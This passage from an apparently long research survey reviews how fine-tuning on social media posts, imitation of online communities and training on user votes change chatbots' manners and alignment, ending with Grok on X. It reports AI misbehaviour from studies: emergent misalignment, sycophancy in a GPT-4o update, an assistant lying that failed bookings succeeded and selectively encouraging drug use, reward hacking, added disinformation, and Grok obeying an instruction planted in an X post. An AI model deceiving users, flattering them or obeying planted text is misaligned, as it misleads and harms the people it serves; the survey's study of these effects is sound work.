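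Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested human text more directly. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment in four open models. The results included many blogs, opinion posts and descriptions of fictional villains. They paired documents with suitable questions and fine-tuned three of the models on the pairs. The most misaligned model gave misaligned answers 4.6 percent of the time and incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. With fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.4 percent, with less than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Fine-tuning on bad advice written by a model had produced misalignment rates of 17 to 35 percent.

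How fine-tuning changes a model's character depends partly on the format of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing the format while keeping the content reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. A question followed by harmful advice gives the model an example of how an assistant answers, which a tweet on its own doesn't. Raw posts may therefore teach a model a lot about hostile people without making it hostile.

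This protection may be weaker in a model with little safety training. Wang and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o that its developers had trained to answer everything, and 7 percent of its answers were misaligned before any further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on benign human text raised that share as much as threefold, mostly by producing more of the same kinds of bad answer. The same posts could therefore cause larger shifts on a platform that deliberately deploys a less restrained chatbot.

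### Predicting a shift from the training text

Developers would like to know what a set of posts will do before they train on it. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and four co-authors introduced in 2025, offer one method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, defines them as differences in means, so the vector for rudeness is

*v* = *m*<sub>rude</sub> − *m*<sub>polite</sub>

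where each *m* is the model's average activation over replies of that kind. To score a new piece of text, one runs it through the model, averages the activations and projects the result onto *v*, which measures how far it lies in the rude direction.

To predict the effect of training, one compares each reply in the training data with the reply that the model would have given to the same prompt:

predicted shift = average of [*a*(training reply) − *a*(own reply)] · *v* / |*v*|

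Here *a* is the average activation for a reply, and |*v*| is the length of the vector. The comparison with the model's own reply matters because a model changes little when it trains on text it would have written anyway.

A real model's activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. If the rude replies average (5, 2) and the polite ones (1, 2), the persona vector is (4, 0), and only the first number matters for rudeness. Suppose a post from the platform gives (4, 7) and the model's own reply gives (1.5, 3). The difference is (2.5, 4), so the post would push the model 2.5 units toward rudeness. The 4 in the second dimension doesn't count toward rudeness and might reflect a change of topic. If this push, averaged over all the posts, is well above zero, the developer should expect a ruder model.

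The method works best if the direction for a trait stays the same while the model trains. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors change direction most early in pretraining and then stabilize, so a finished model's vectors should still be usable after moderate fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues ran a related test using features from sparse autoencoders instead of persona vectors. For each of 23 features, they fine-tuned a model on the thousand human-written documents that activated the feature most. The feature became more active in 21 cases, but the documents didn't make the models reliably misaligned, so correctly predicting a change in a model's internals can still leave its behavior hard to predict.

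### Training on replies from Reddit

The best recent evidence on traits comes from *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter assistant, on personal problems and the advice people gave in reply, much of it from Reddit, and then had it advise people in new situations. This training is closer to what a platform chatbot does than plain next-word training on posts, because the model learns to respond as the users do.

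The researchers ran both models' replies through the original assistant and projected its activations onto persona vectors for seven traits. On average, the fine-tuned model's replies shifted 2.4 standard deviations toward impolite, 2.1 toward apathetic, 1.6 toward humorous and 1.5 toward evil, where one standard deviation is the typical variation among the original assistant's replies. If the original replies follow a bell curve, the fine-tuned model's average reply is less polite than about 99 percent of them.

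The label "evil" needs some caution, since a direction with that name does not show that the model is evil. The label "impoliteness" has better support, because its direction almost perfectly separated replies that another model had judged contemptuous from the rest.

Human readers also preferred the original assistant. Kumar and colleagues asked 178 people with experience of giving advice to rank replies without knowing their source. The replies came from the original assistant and three models trained to imitate human replies, two of which also learned a plan or a reconstructed line of reasoning. Each of the three beat the original in only about a quarter of the rankings, both for what the person seeking advice would want now and for what would help them later.

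Some of the harshness went beyond the human examples. In 199 test situations, the human reply challenged the person constructively, but the imitation models were harsh without offering any way forward in 57 to 68 percent of these cases. They had learned that people on such forums push back, but often not how to do it usefully. This resembles how speakers tend to converge toward a stereotype of how others talk, although a 7-billion-parameter model may be too weak to write constructive criticism in that style.

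The human wording seems to have caused much of the shift. In another version of the training, the assistant wrote candidate replies, and the researchers selected those whose approach, such as comforting or challenging, best matched the human reply. The assistant then learned to challenge people more often, but its replies stayed within about 0.3 standard deviations of the original on all seven traits. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned GPT-4o was less incoherent and less misaligned when a model had lightly rewritten the human answers before training.

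Kumar and colleagues tested traits on the same kind of advice that the model had trained on, so their results don't show that it would be as rude in other tasks, such as explaining a tax form. Brach and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant on Reddit posts and used a broader check, a set of open questions designed to reveal misalignment. The original assistant scored 93 out of 100 for alignment. The score was 92.5 after the lightest training, 75 after a medium amount, with a margin of error of almost 17 points, and 87 after the heaviest. A matched set of posts from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, had similar effects, so the decline was not specific to posts by humans.

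### Style, traits and competence

Style changes most readily. GPT-4chan wrote like its board, the Llama model trained on short tweets cut its reasoning short, and the advice model became blunter and more humorous. Only some of these changes are certain to be convergence on the platform's style. Llama's immediate answers fit the brevity of tweets, but the study didn't measure whether its slang, punctuation or function words had moved toward Twitter's. Experiments that train a model to imitate a community are a better test of that.

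Lost competence is the best-documented change in finished assistants. Besides the losses on reasoning, long texts and TruthfulQA, the advice model trained on human replies scored 0.23 lower on a test of following instructions and 0.18 lower on school mathematics, both on a scale from 0 to 1. These losses are lasting, but they are not traits picked up from a platform's culture. Twitter's users, for example, are not known to have trouble finding a name in a four-page text. Training on posts can make a model less capable without making it more like the people who wrote them.

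Style and competence are also hard to measure separately. A model that has learned to give short answers will do worse on problems that need several steps, even if it could still solve them when pushed to answer at greater length. A model that no longer follows instructions well may sound indifferent or rude because it ignores what the user asked.

There is good evidence that training an assistant on users' replies can make its own replies less polite and less caring, at least on similar questions. Raw posts probably have a weaker effect. The most consistent sign of that effect is a small drop in agreeableness after training on short, popular tweets, while the large increase in psychopathy appeared in only one model on one test. None of the experiments shows that ordinary posts alone give an assistant a malicious character.

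Training a chatbot on a platform's replies as examples of how to answer can change its manners more than training it on the same number of posts as plain text. Its manners may change even if the developer doesn't choose rude examples, because Kumar and colleagues found that selecting higher-quality human replies did not prevent a loss of quality.

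## How closely a fine-tuned model can copy an online community

Training assistants on tweets and forum advice changed them in ways the researchers did not intend. Other researchers want a model to imitate a community, usually to simulate how its members would react to news or a new policy. Their results give an idea of how far a model can converge on a community when that is the goal.

### Building a copy

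In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) describe the whole procedure and try it on 112 subreddits (Reddit's forums) related to urban well-being. They collected about 16 million comments and kept the 301,429 users who had commented at least ten times across two or more subreddits.

The researchers then grouped users into communities by subreddit. They also grouped users who post in the same set of subreddits, reply to each other or write about similar things, since these users might have more in common than members of a single subreddit. Another definition combined shared subreddits with similar writing. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each definition, using only its ten largest communities.

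An adapter is a small set of added weights. Training leaves each original weight matrix *W* alone and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + *BA*

(apart from a constant scaling factor). A matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns contains 4 million numbers. In this study *B* had 16 columns and *A* had 16 rows, so for a matrix of that size they would together contain only 64,000 numbers. The change lasts unless a developer removes the adapter.

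The model was Granite 4.1-3B, a small assistant from IBM. In each training example, the system prompt named the community and the user's message contained a post and some of the comments below it. The model learned to produce the reply a member had written.

The table shows three of the measures the researchers used on replies held back from training. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real replies. A perplexity of 58 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 58 equally likely tokens. The recognition score measures how well a simple classifier can tell which of ten communities a generated reply is meant to come from, where guessing would score about 0.10. MAUVE compares the distribution of generated text with that of real text, and a higher score means a closer match.

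| Definition of a community | Perplexity | Recognition | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.0 | – | 0.025 |
| Same subreddit | 38.3 | 0.262 | 0.079 |
| Shared set of subreddits | 40.6 | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| Blend of shared subreddits and similar writing | 42.6 | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| Replies to each other | 43.5 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| Similar writing | 49.0 | 0.132 | 0.205 |

Every adapter improved on the original model, and the mix of positive and negative replies moved much closer to the real one. But the communities were only modestly recognisable to a classifier. Some of that recognition probably comes from topic, since a classifier can identify a cycling forum by the word "bike". Ghaffari and colleagues did not test the classifier on the original model's replies to the same posts, so it is unclear how much of the score is due to fine-tuning.

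The definitions of community that made communities easiest to recognise also made the text least natural. The subreddit adapter may have exaggerated each forum's typical vocabulary. Its replies were also the most repetitive, which fits this explanation, but the study did not test it.

### Whether the copy resembles the right community

In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) controlled for topic better. They fine-tuned Llama 3 separately on tweets from six Twitter communities concerned with diet and body image, including one that promoted eating disorders and one that criticised diet culture. They removed hashtags, emojis and mentions so the models could not rely on them. Each model then wrote tweets about the same 27 topics.

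A classifier trained on real tweets identified the right community for 74 percent of real tweets it had not seen. It scored 0.53 on the fine-tuned models' tweets and 0.40 on tweets from the original Llama with 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. Guessing would score about 0.17. These measures are not quite comparable, but they suggest that fine-tuning closed well over half of the gap between guessing and real tweets. A human annotator who knew these communities also preferred the fine-tuned model's tweet in 248 of 300 pairs.

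Fine-tuning brought the distributions of emotion and toxicity in the model's tweets closer to those in the real tweets for most communities. But for a community that discussed weight-loss drugs, the fine-tuned model's tweets were further in meaning from the real ones than the prompted model's.

The models also seem to have picked up some of the communities' judgements. Chu and colleagues gave the models a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. The model of the community that promoted eating disorders scored 45.0 for concern about weight and shape, against 13.3 for the model of the community that criticised diet culture. This ranking is plausible, but no members of these communities took the questionnaire, so the scores may be wrong.

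### Telling a copy from a person

A model's reply can resemble those of a community's members and still be recognisable as machine-written. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues tested this in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025). They had nine open models reply to posts on X, Bluesky and the subreddit r/politics as particular users would. Three were versions of Llama 3.1, two were versions of Mistral 7B, and the others were Apertus, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen models. One Llama model had 70 billion parameters, and the other eight models had between 4 and 8 billion.

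The researchers compared five set-ups, each of which added something to the one before:

1. a bare request for a reply
2. a description of the user, written by GPT-4o
3. ten of the user's earlier replies
4. relevant earlier posts by the same user
5. fine-tuning on the platform's replies

For each set-up, they trained a classifier to tell generated replies from real ones, using equal numbers of both so guessing would be right half the time.

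When the models were given only the description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time for every model and platform. The best set-up usually lowered this by about 10 points, and most base models ended up between 75 and 85 percent. The description made almost no difference. Adding earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2 to 6 points, and adding relevant posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning helped some instruction-tuned models but made several base models easier to detect. Imitation worked best on X and worst on Reddit, and the largest model was no better at it than the small ones.

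Fine-tuning looks more useful in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) by Münker, Schwager and colleagues. They fine-tuned the assistant Qwen3 8B on 5,000 examples from X, and its replies became more like human ones on all four groups of measures, in both English and German. Pagan and colleagues may have found less benefit because they always added fine-tuning last, when the prompt already contained examples from which the model could learn much the same things.

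A model can learn a platform's format, such as the usual length of a reply, from either fine-tuning or examples in its prompt. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026), Schwager, Münker and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B predict how users of X would reply to a post. With no information about the user, the model wrote replies 4.4 times as long as the real ones. Fine-tuning reduced the ratio to 1.0, and adding up to 29 of the user's earlier exchanges to the prompt reduced it to 1.1 without any training.

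### What is easy to copy and what is not

Surface features are the easiest to copy. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) compared real tweets with tweets GPT-4o generated before and after fine-tuning on 2,000 tweets. It scored each feature on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every generated tweet has more of the feature than every real one. After fine-tuning, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 for emojis, from 0.60 to 0.08 for length, and from 0.39 to −0.02 for contractions. The score for hashtags went from 0.26 to −0.29, which means the model went from using too many to using too few.

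Meaning is much harder to copy. When Llama already had a user's history and a short biography, fine-tuning improved its word choice and length but hardly brought its replies closer in meaning to the real ones. In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning corrected the length but moved the meaning further from the real replies. In an English example from Schwager and colleagues, someone complains about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user agreed that this was the story of their life, while the fine-tuned model wrote, "You should be grateful you have a job," which would pass for a reply on X but takes the opposite side.

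Pagan and colleagues argue that sounding human and matching a person's meaning are competing goals. The set-ups that best fooled the classifier did produce replies slightly further in meaning from the real ones, with median similarity on Reddit falling from 0.25 to 0.20. But another result suggests that the two goals are closer to unrelated. Each model wrote 20 replies to a post, and the researchers picked the one that looked most human and the one closest in meaning to the real reply. The two picks were the same reply about 5 to 10 percent of the time. If the goals competed, this should happen less often than the 5 percent expected by chance.

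Models seem to copy emotion moderately well. After all the adjustments in the nine-model comparison, toxicity was still one of the best clues for telling generated replies from real ones on X and Reddit, and words for positive or negative emotion still helped identify some models' replies. Münker and colleagues found that Qwen's replies were too cheerful when it was only prompted, as one might expect from an assistant.

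*Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026) by Jain, Jain and colleagues also concludes that emotion is harder to copy than form, but its evidence is weaker. The study prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, a model several generations old, to imitate individual users of r/science. When a feature was clearly present in the real comment, the model reproduced it about 91 percent of the time for sentence type (statement or question), 74 percent for formality and 60 percent for emotion. But there were six emotions and only two levels of formality, so random guessing would also do worse on emotion. When the researchers also counted features that the model correctly left out, emotion scored higher than formality, at about 82 percent against 68, partly because some emotions, such as love, are rare on a science forum.

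The direction of the emotional error is also unclear. Jain and colleagues say that the model understated joy and overstated anger. But they define the difference as the user's score minus the model's, so their test statistics imply that the model overstated joy and understated anger, which would fit better with Qwen's excessive cheerfulness.

### Right on average, wrong on the post

A simulated community can have the right mix of reactions and still react to the wrong things. Suppose a forum responds sarcastically to 20 out of 100 news stories, and a model is also sarcastic about 20 but picks them at random. The model's share of sarcasm is exactly right, but on average only 4 of its sarcastic replies will be to stories the forum was sarcastic about. It will also match the forum on 64 stories where neither was sarcastic, for a total of 68. A model that was never sarcastic would match on 80,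 even though its share of sarcasm would be wrong.

In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) looked for this problem in 207 subreddits. They collected 9,947 popular comments on news about COVID-19 from 2020 and had two versions of Gemini, neither of which they fine-tuned, write a comment on each story. The first prompt contained the headline and the start of the article, the second added the subreddit's name, and the third added the subreddit's description and an instruction to reason about the community before answering. GPT-5 labelled the tone of every comment with one adjective, such as "sarcastic" or "hopeful", and the researchers derived a positive, negative or neutral attitude from it.

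Naming the subreddit made the simulated communities more realistic overall. The most negative real communities became more likely to be the most negative in the simulation too, especially with the newer model. The match on individual posts improved much less. In the table, a tone counts as a match if any of the real comments on that post had it. Of the real comments, 22.2 percent were sarcastic.

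| | Article only | Subreddit named | Description and reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: sarcastic comments | 37.3% | 30.2% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: tone matches | 36% | 35% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: attitude matches | 63% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: sarcastic comments | 35.1% | 28.4% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: tone matches | 31% | 34% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: attitude matches | 59% | 63% | 62% |

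Gemini 2.5 Pro produced almost exactly the right amount of sarcasm, but it matched fewer posts than when it was given no information about the community. The newer model kept some of its gain from being given the subreddit's name. The effect also varied widely between communities. With the name added, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the tone better in 79 subreddits and worse in 85.

How matches were counted may explain much of the older model's decline. Each post had about 4.5 real comments. If 22 percent of comments are sarcastic and spread evenly, the chance that a post has at least one is 1 − 0.78<sup>4.5</sup>, or about 67 percent. Sarcastic comments probably cluster on certain posts, so the true figure should be lower, but sarcasm is still a good guess for almost any story. A model that becomes less sarcastic can therefore lose matches even if it represents the community more accurately.

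When the prompt asked only for a "Reddit-style" comment, both models were sarcastic more than one and a half times as often as real users. Accommodation theory would predict this exaggeration. The models were also too negative about news that real users had received neutrally or well. Qwen erred in the other direction on X, so a model's emotional bias seems to depend partly on whom it is told to imitate.

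### Assistant training, data or measure

Assistant training is one reason models have trouble copying a community. In the nine-model comparison, base models were generally harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones. The cleanest evidence comes from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, because the two Mistral models belong to different releases.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the choices of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models predicted these choices better than assistants did in nearly every direct comparison. Their advantage was small but grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. However, a model fine-tuned on human choices predicted them better than its base model did, even in experiments it had not seen.

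Fine-tuning seems able to remove much of the assistant's style on social media too. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) simulated whole discussion threads with models fine-tuned on Bluesky posts. A classifier correctly identified 95.3 percent of threads as real or simulated when the model had started as a Qwen assistant, and 94.7 percent when it had started as a Llama base model. The figure was 99.5 percent with Gemma, a smaller base model, so starting from a base model doesn't guarantee a good copy.

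Missing information is a bigger obstacle to predicting particular reactions. Wen and colleagues gave the models only the first 500 characters of each article, and both studies of replies on X left out posts with links or images. Members of a community also disagree with each other. In the COVID-19 data, the most popular real comment matched the community's overall attitude only 68 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a randomly chosen tone. Gemini models given the subreddit's name matched it 62 or 63 percent of the time, nearly as often as the top comment. The similarity scores of Pagan and colleagues have no such human baseline, so it is hard to say whether a median of 0.25 is poor.

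How closely a model appears to match a community's style also depends heavily on the measure. Dawkins and colleagues trained a classifier to tell single tweets by their fine-tuned GPT-4o from tweets by real people, and it was right about 72 percent of the time. The classifier for the Bluesky simulations, which judged whole threads, was right about 95 percent of the time. The Bluesky copies were not necessarily worse, because small differences that hardly show in one reply add up over a thread. For example, if a classifier is right about each reply 70 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over a thread of 15 replies will be right 95 percent of the time.

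These classifiers also distinguish people from machines, not one platform's style from another's, so they don't directly measure whether a model has converged on a platform. After the adjustments in the nine-model comparison, the most useful feature for telling people from machines was average word length. A model could adopt nearly all of a forum's habits and still be detected because it used slightly longer words. It could also pass as human by writing a bland, casual reply that would fit in on any platform. The test in which a classifier had to name the community measures convergence more directly, and there fine-tuning on up to 10,000 tweets clearly beat showing the model examples.

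Human readers are much easier to fool than classifiers. They could tell the fine-tuned GPT-4o's tweets from real ones only 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. A fairly small amount of fine-tuning may therefore be enough to make a chatbot that answers people in public sound like one of the platform's users, even if it often reacts differently than they would.

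## Audience approval as a training signal

Users' votes can give a chatbot a platform's tastes even if the developer never trains it on the platform's posts.

### From votes to a reward

Users can't vote on every reply a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what users would like. It learns from preference pairs. Each pair contains two replies to the same message and a label for the one people preferred. The reward model gives every reply a score *r*, and training lowers this loss:

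−log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns the difference in scores into a probability that people will prefer the first reply.

Suppose someone on a baking forum asks why their bread didn't rise. One reply explains how to test the yeast, and another jokes that the loaf lacks ambition. An untrained reward model might give the careful answer a score of 1 and the joke 0, implying a 27 percent chance that the forum prefers the joke. If the forum upvoted the joke, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training reduces this loss by raising the joke's score and lowering the careful answer's. If the forum prefers jokes in 80 percent of such pairs, the average loss is lowest when jokes score about 1.39 points higher than careful answers, which is log(0.8/0.2).

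The developer then trains the chatbot to write high-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

*p*<sub>old</sub>(*y* | *c*) × e<sup>*r*(*y*)/β</sup>

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot used to joke in 5 percent of its replies, it will joke in about 17 percent when β is 1, 46 percent when β is 0.5, and 93 percent when β is 0.25. A forum that prefers jokes four times out of five can therefore end up with a chatbot that hardly ever gives a straight answer.

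This exaggeration happens even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. Errors in the reward model add to it, because training favours replies that it scores too highly. The 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this reward hacking and lists repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated replies among its effects.

### Reddit votes as preference pairs

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 preference pairs from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the dataset includes a pair only if the later comment scored higher. A reward model trained on the pairs picked the preferred comment about 73 percent of the time, and between 65 and 80 percent on individual subreddits.

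The researchers warn that a model trained on one subreddit's votes will do poorly on an unrelated subreddit. If a model trained on a cooking forum does poorly on a car forum, the forums may have different tastes, or the model may have learned to recognise good cooking advice but know too little about cars.

The baking forum above would probably not have been in the dataset, because the researchers chose well-moderated subreddits where users value helpful answers. Even in those subreddits, the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more accurate one. Scores are public, and a high score attracts more upvotes, so a reward model may partly learn the taste of early voters.

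### Hearts and thumbs from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reward on Meta AI, a chatbot whose users can put a heart on a reply. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and assigned users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million messages.

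| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28 percent rise means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The change in manner was easier to see. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though its replies did not get longer.

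The model also began to say goodbye too early. Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The reward model gave a high score to one reply that answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

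This is strong evidence that approval can change a chatbot's persona, since real users supplied the hearts and the comparison was randomised. It is weaker evidence about a platform's culture, because the hearts came from conversations with an assistant and were most common in a few kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing.

OpenAI had a related problem with a GPT-4o update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

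OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

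User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users who tried the update liked it. Testing whether users like a chatbot is unlikely to reveal that it has learned to please them too much.

More recent evidence suggests that developers have become warier of such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose uses include romantic role-play. Its developers found that models trained to predict thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom gave one to replies that asked for clarification, so the reward favoured flattery and wordy answers. The developers now use these predictions only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies.

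Ranking can also work without further training of the chatbot. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), the chatbot drafted several replies, and a reward model trained on signals such as how many more messages users wrote chose which one to send. The users' preferences were stored in the reward model's weights, so the developer could have removed their influence by switching that model off.

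### Training on simulated audiences

Experiments with more harmful kinds of approval have used simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In a booking task, the assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

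In a therapy setting, only some of the simulated users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when just 2 percent of users did so, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. An average over all conversations would also have hidden how the assistant treated this small group.

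Safeguards helped only partly. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of making them. The researchers deliberately simulated users whose approval could be gamed, so these results show what such feedback can teach a model, but not how often real users give it.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had models compete for a simulated audience's approval. Two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different biographies, who chose between two messages and explained their choices. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the messages most of the audience preferred.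 In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's explanations.

The table shows the results with text feedback. The approval column gives how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50 percent would mean no improvement. GPT-4o judged whether a message contained false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Approval | False or misleading, before | After |
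|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Approval rose in every case, and false content rose in all but one, although the models were instructed to stick to the facts. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose, from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama. One trained model wrote about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" where the original had called the candidate a defender of the Constitution.

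The study's best-known figure is a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media. That figure is for Qwen, whose share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's posts became more accurate. Some of the false claims were minor. In the study's example, a post said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78.

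The abstract also combines results from different models. It pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populism. The vote gain is from Llama trained with text feedback, but the increases in disinformation and populism are from Qwen trained with the simpler method, which raised Qwen's votes by only 2.4 points.

No real voters or social media users took part. El and Zou did ask people to compare Llama's sales pitches, and the participants preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, close to the simulated result. But that test measured only the pitches' appeal. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know a claim is false and punish the model for it.

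Describing the audience by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography also changed the results. Approval still rose, and populism rose by 14 to 25 percent of its original level. But election disinformation did not rise on average, and disinformation on social media rose in only one of the four combinations of model and training method. Populism seems to have appealed to both audiences, while the reward for false claims depended on the audience.

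### Wanting approval and training for it

People converge mainly to gain approval, and approval is what training increases in these experiments. Training differs from human convergence when the reward model misses the cause of the approval. A person who wanted to be liked would not answer "hello" with "bye", because they would understand that people had liked the conversation, not the word "bye".

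On a public platform, most likes may come from onlookers rather than the user the chatbot is answering. If the chatbot learned to humiliate that user because onlookers enjoyed it, it would be converging toward the onlookers and diverging from the user. Ratings in private conversations come from the user, so they are more likely to produce flattery. None of these experiments directly compares the two kinds of feedback.

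People do not always reward writing that resembles their own. Someone who asks a frantic question full of typing errors may well upvote a calm, tidy answer. Training on approval can therefore move a chatbot closer to a community's norms but further from the way its members write.

### One community's taste or everyone's

Many audiences like cheerfulness, flattery and agreement, so a chatbot that learns them hasn't necessarily adopted a particular platform's culture. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) provide a better test in *ComPO*, using votes from 187 subreddits on science, history, finance, politics, and gender and sexuality. They trained reward models on more than a million preference pairs, with and without the subreddit's name.

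Giving the reward models the community's name made little difference. Without it, they picked the more popular comment 63 to 66 percent of the time, and adding it improved accuracy by between 0.1 percentage points for science and 1.2 for gender and sexuality. Most of their ability to predict votes therefore did not depend on being told which community was voting. Some of that ability may still have been specific to a community, because a question often reveals where someone posted it.

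The subreddit's name mattered more when the researchers trained chat models on the votes. GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit, and it chose the model trained with names over the one trained without them in 55 to 62 percent of cases. When the researchers gave the model the name of a random subreddit from the same subject area, its answers beat the ones it gave with the correct name only 41 percent of the time in politics and 48 percent in finance.

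Yet both models did about equally well against a model that had only learned to imitate popular comments. In politics, the one trained with names won 62.0 percent of these comparisons and the one trained without them won 61.4 percent. In the other subjects, the difference was also less than a percentage point. Most of the improvement over imitation seems to come from learning what gets upvotes in general, with a smaller part from learning each community's taste.

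GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes of these communities, so the human ratings are a useful check, although many raters did not regularly use the subreddits they judged. The raters preferred the answers of the model trained with names by 46.5 to 37.1 percent overall, and by 50.6 to 27.6 percent for r/Conservative. That subreddit's votes may differ from Reddit's general taste more than most subreddits' votes do. If so, training on Reddit votes as a whole would teach a chatbot the majority's politics even when it answered conservatives.

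## Grok on X: instructions, threads and live search

Votes affect a chatbot only after its developer trains on them, but a thread can affect its next reply. X's chatbot, Grok, shows how much instructions, threads and search results can change a chatbot's manner without retraining.

### How people use the @grok account

Grok began answering people in X threads in March 2025. When a user writes "@grok" in a post, X's software gives the model a context that includes a system prompt written for the account, the user's post and earlier posts from the thread. The model may also search X or the web. Its reply appears in the thread, where anyone can read it.

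*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes the usual ranking of authority, in which a model should follow the system prompt first, then the user, and search results last. Grok did not always follow this ranking. In February 2025, someone posted a made-up word on X along with an instruction to write a haiku. When people then used that word in a question, Grok found the post and answered with a haiku. The programmer Simon Willison, who reports the trick in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, could hardly imagine a more hostile place than X for a chatbot that reads strangers' posts.

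Most people use the account for more ordinary purposes. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, collected 41,735 English-language interactions between August and November 2025. In the last week of August, more than 7.1 million posts called on Grok. Grok answered about 62 percent of the posts that tagged it during the study. xAI limits how much people can use Grok without paying, which may explain why some posts went unanswered.

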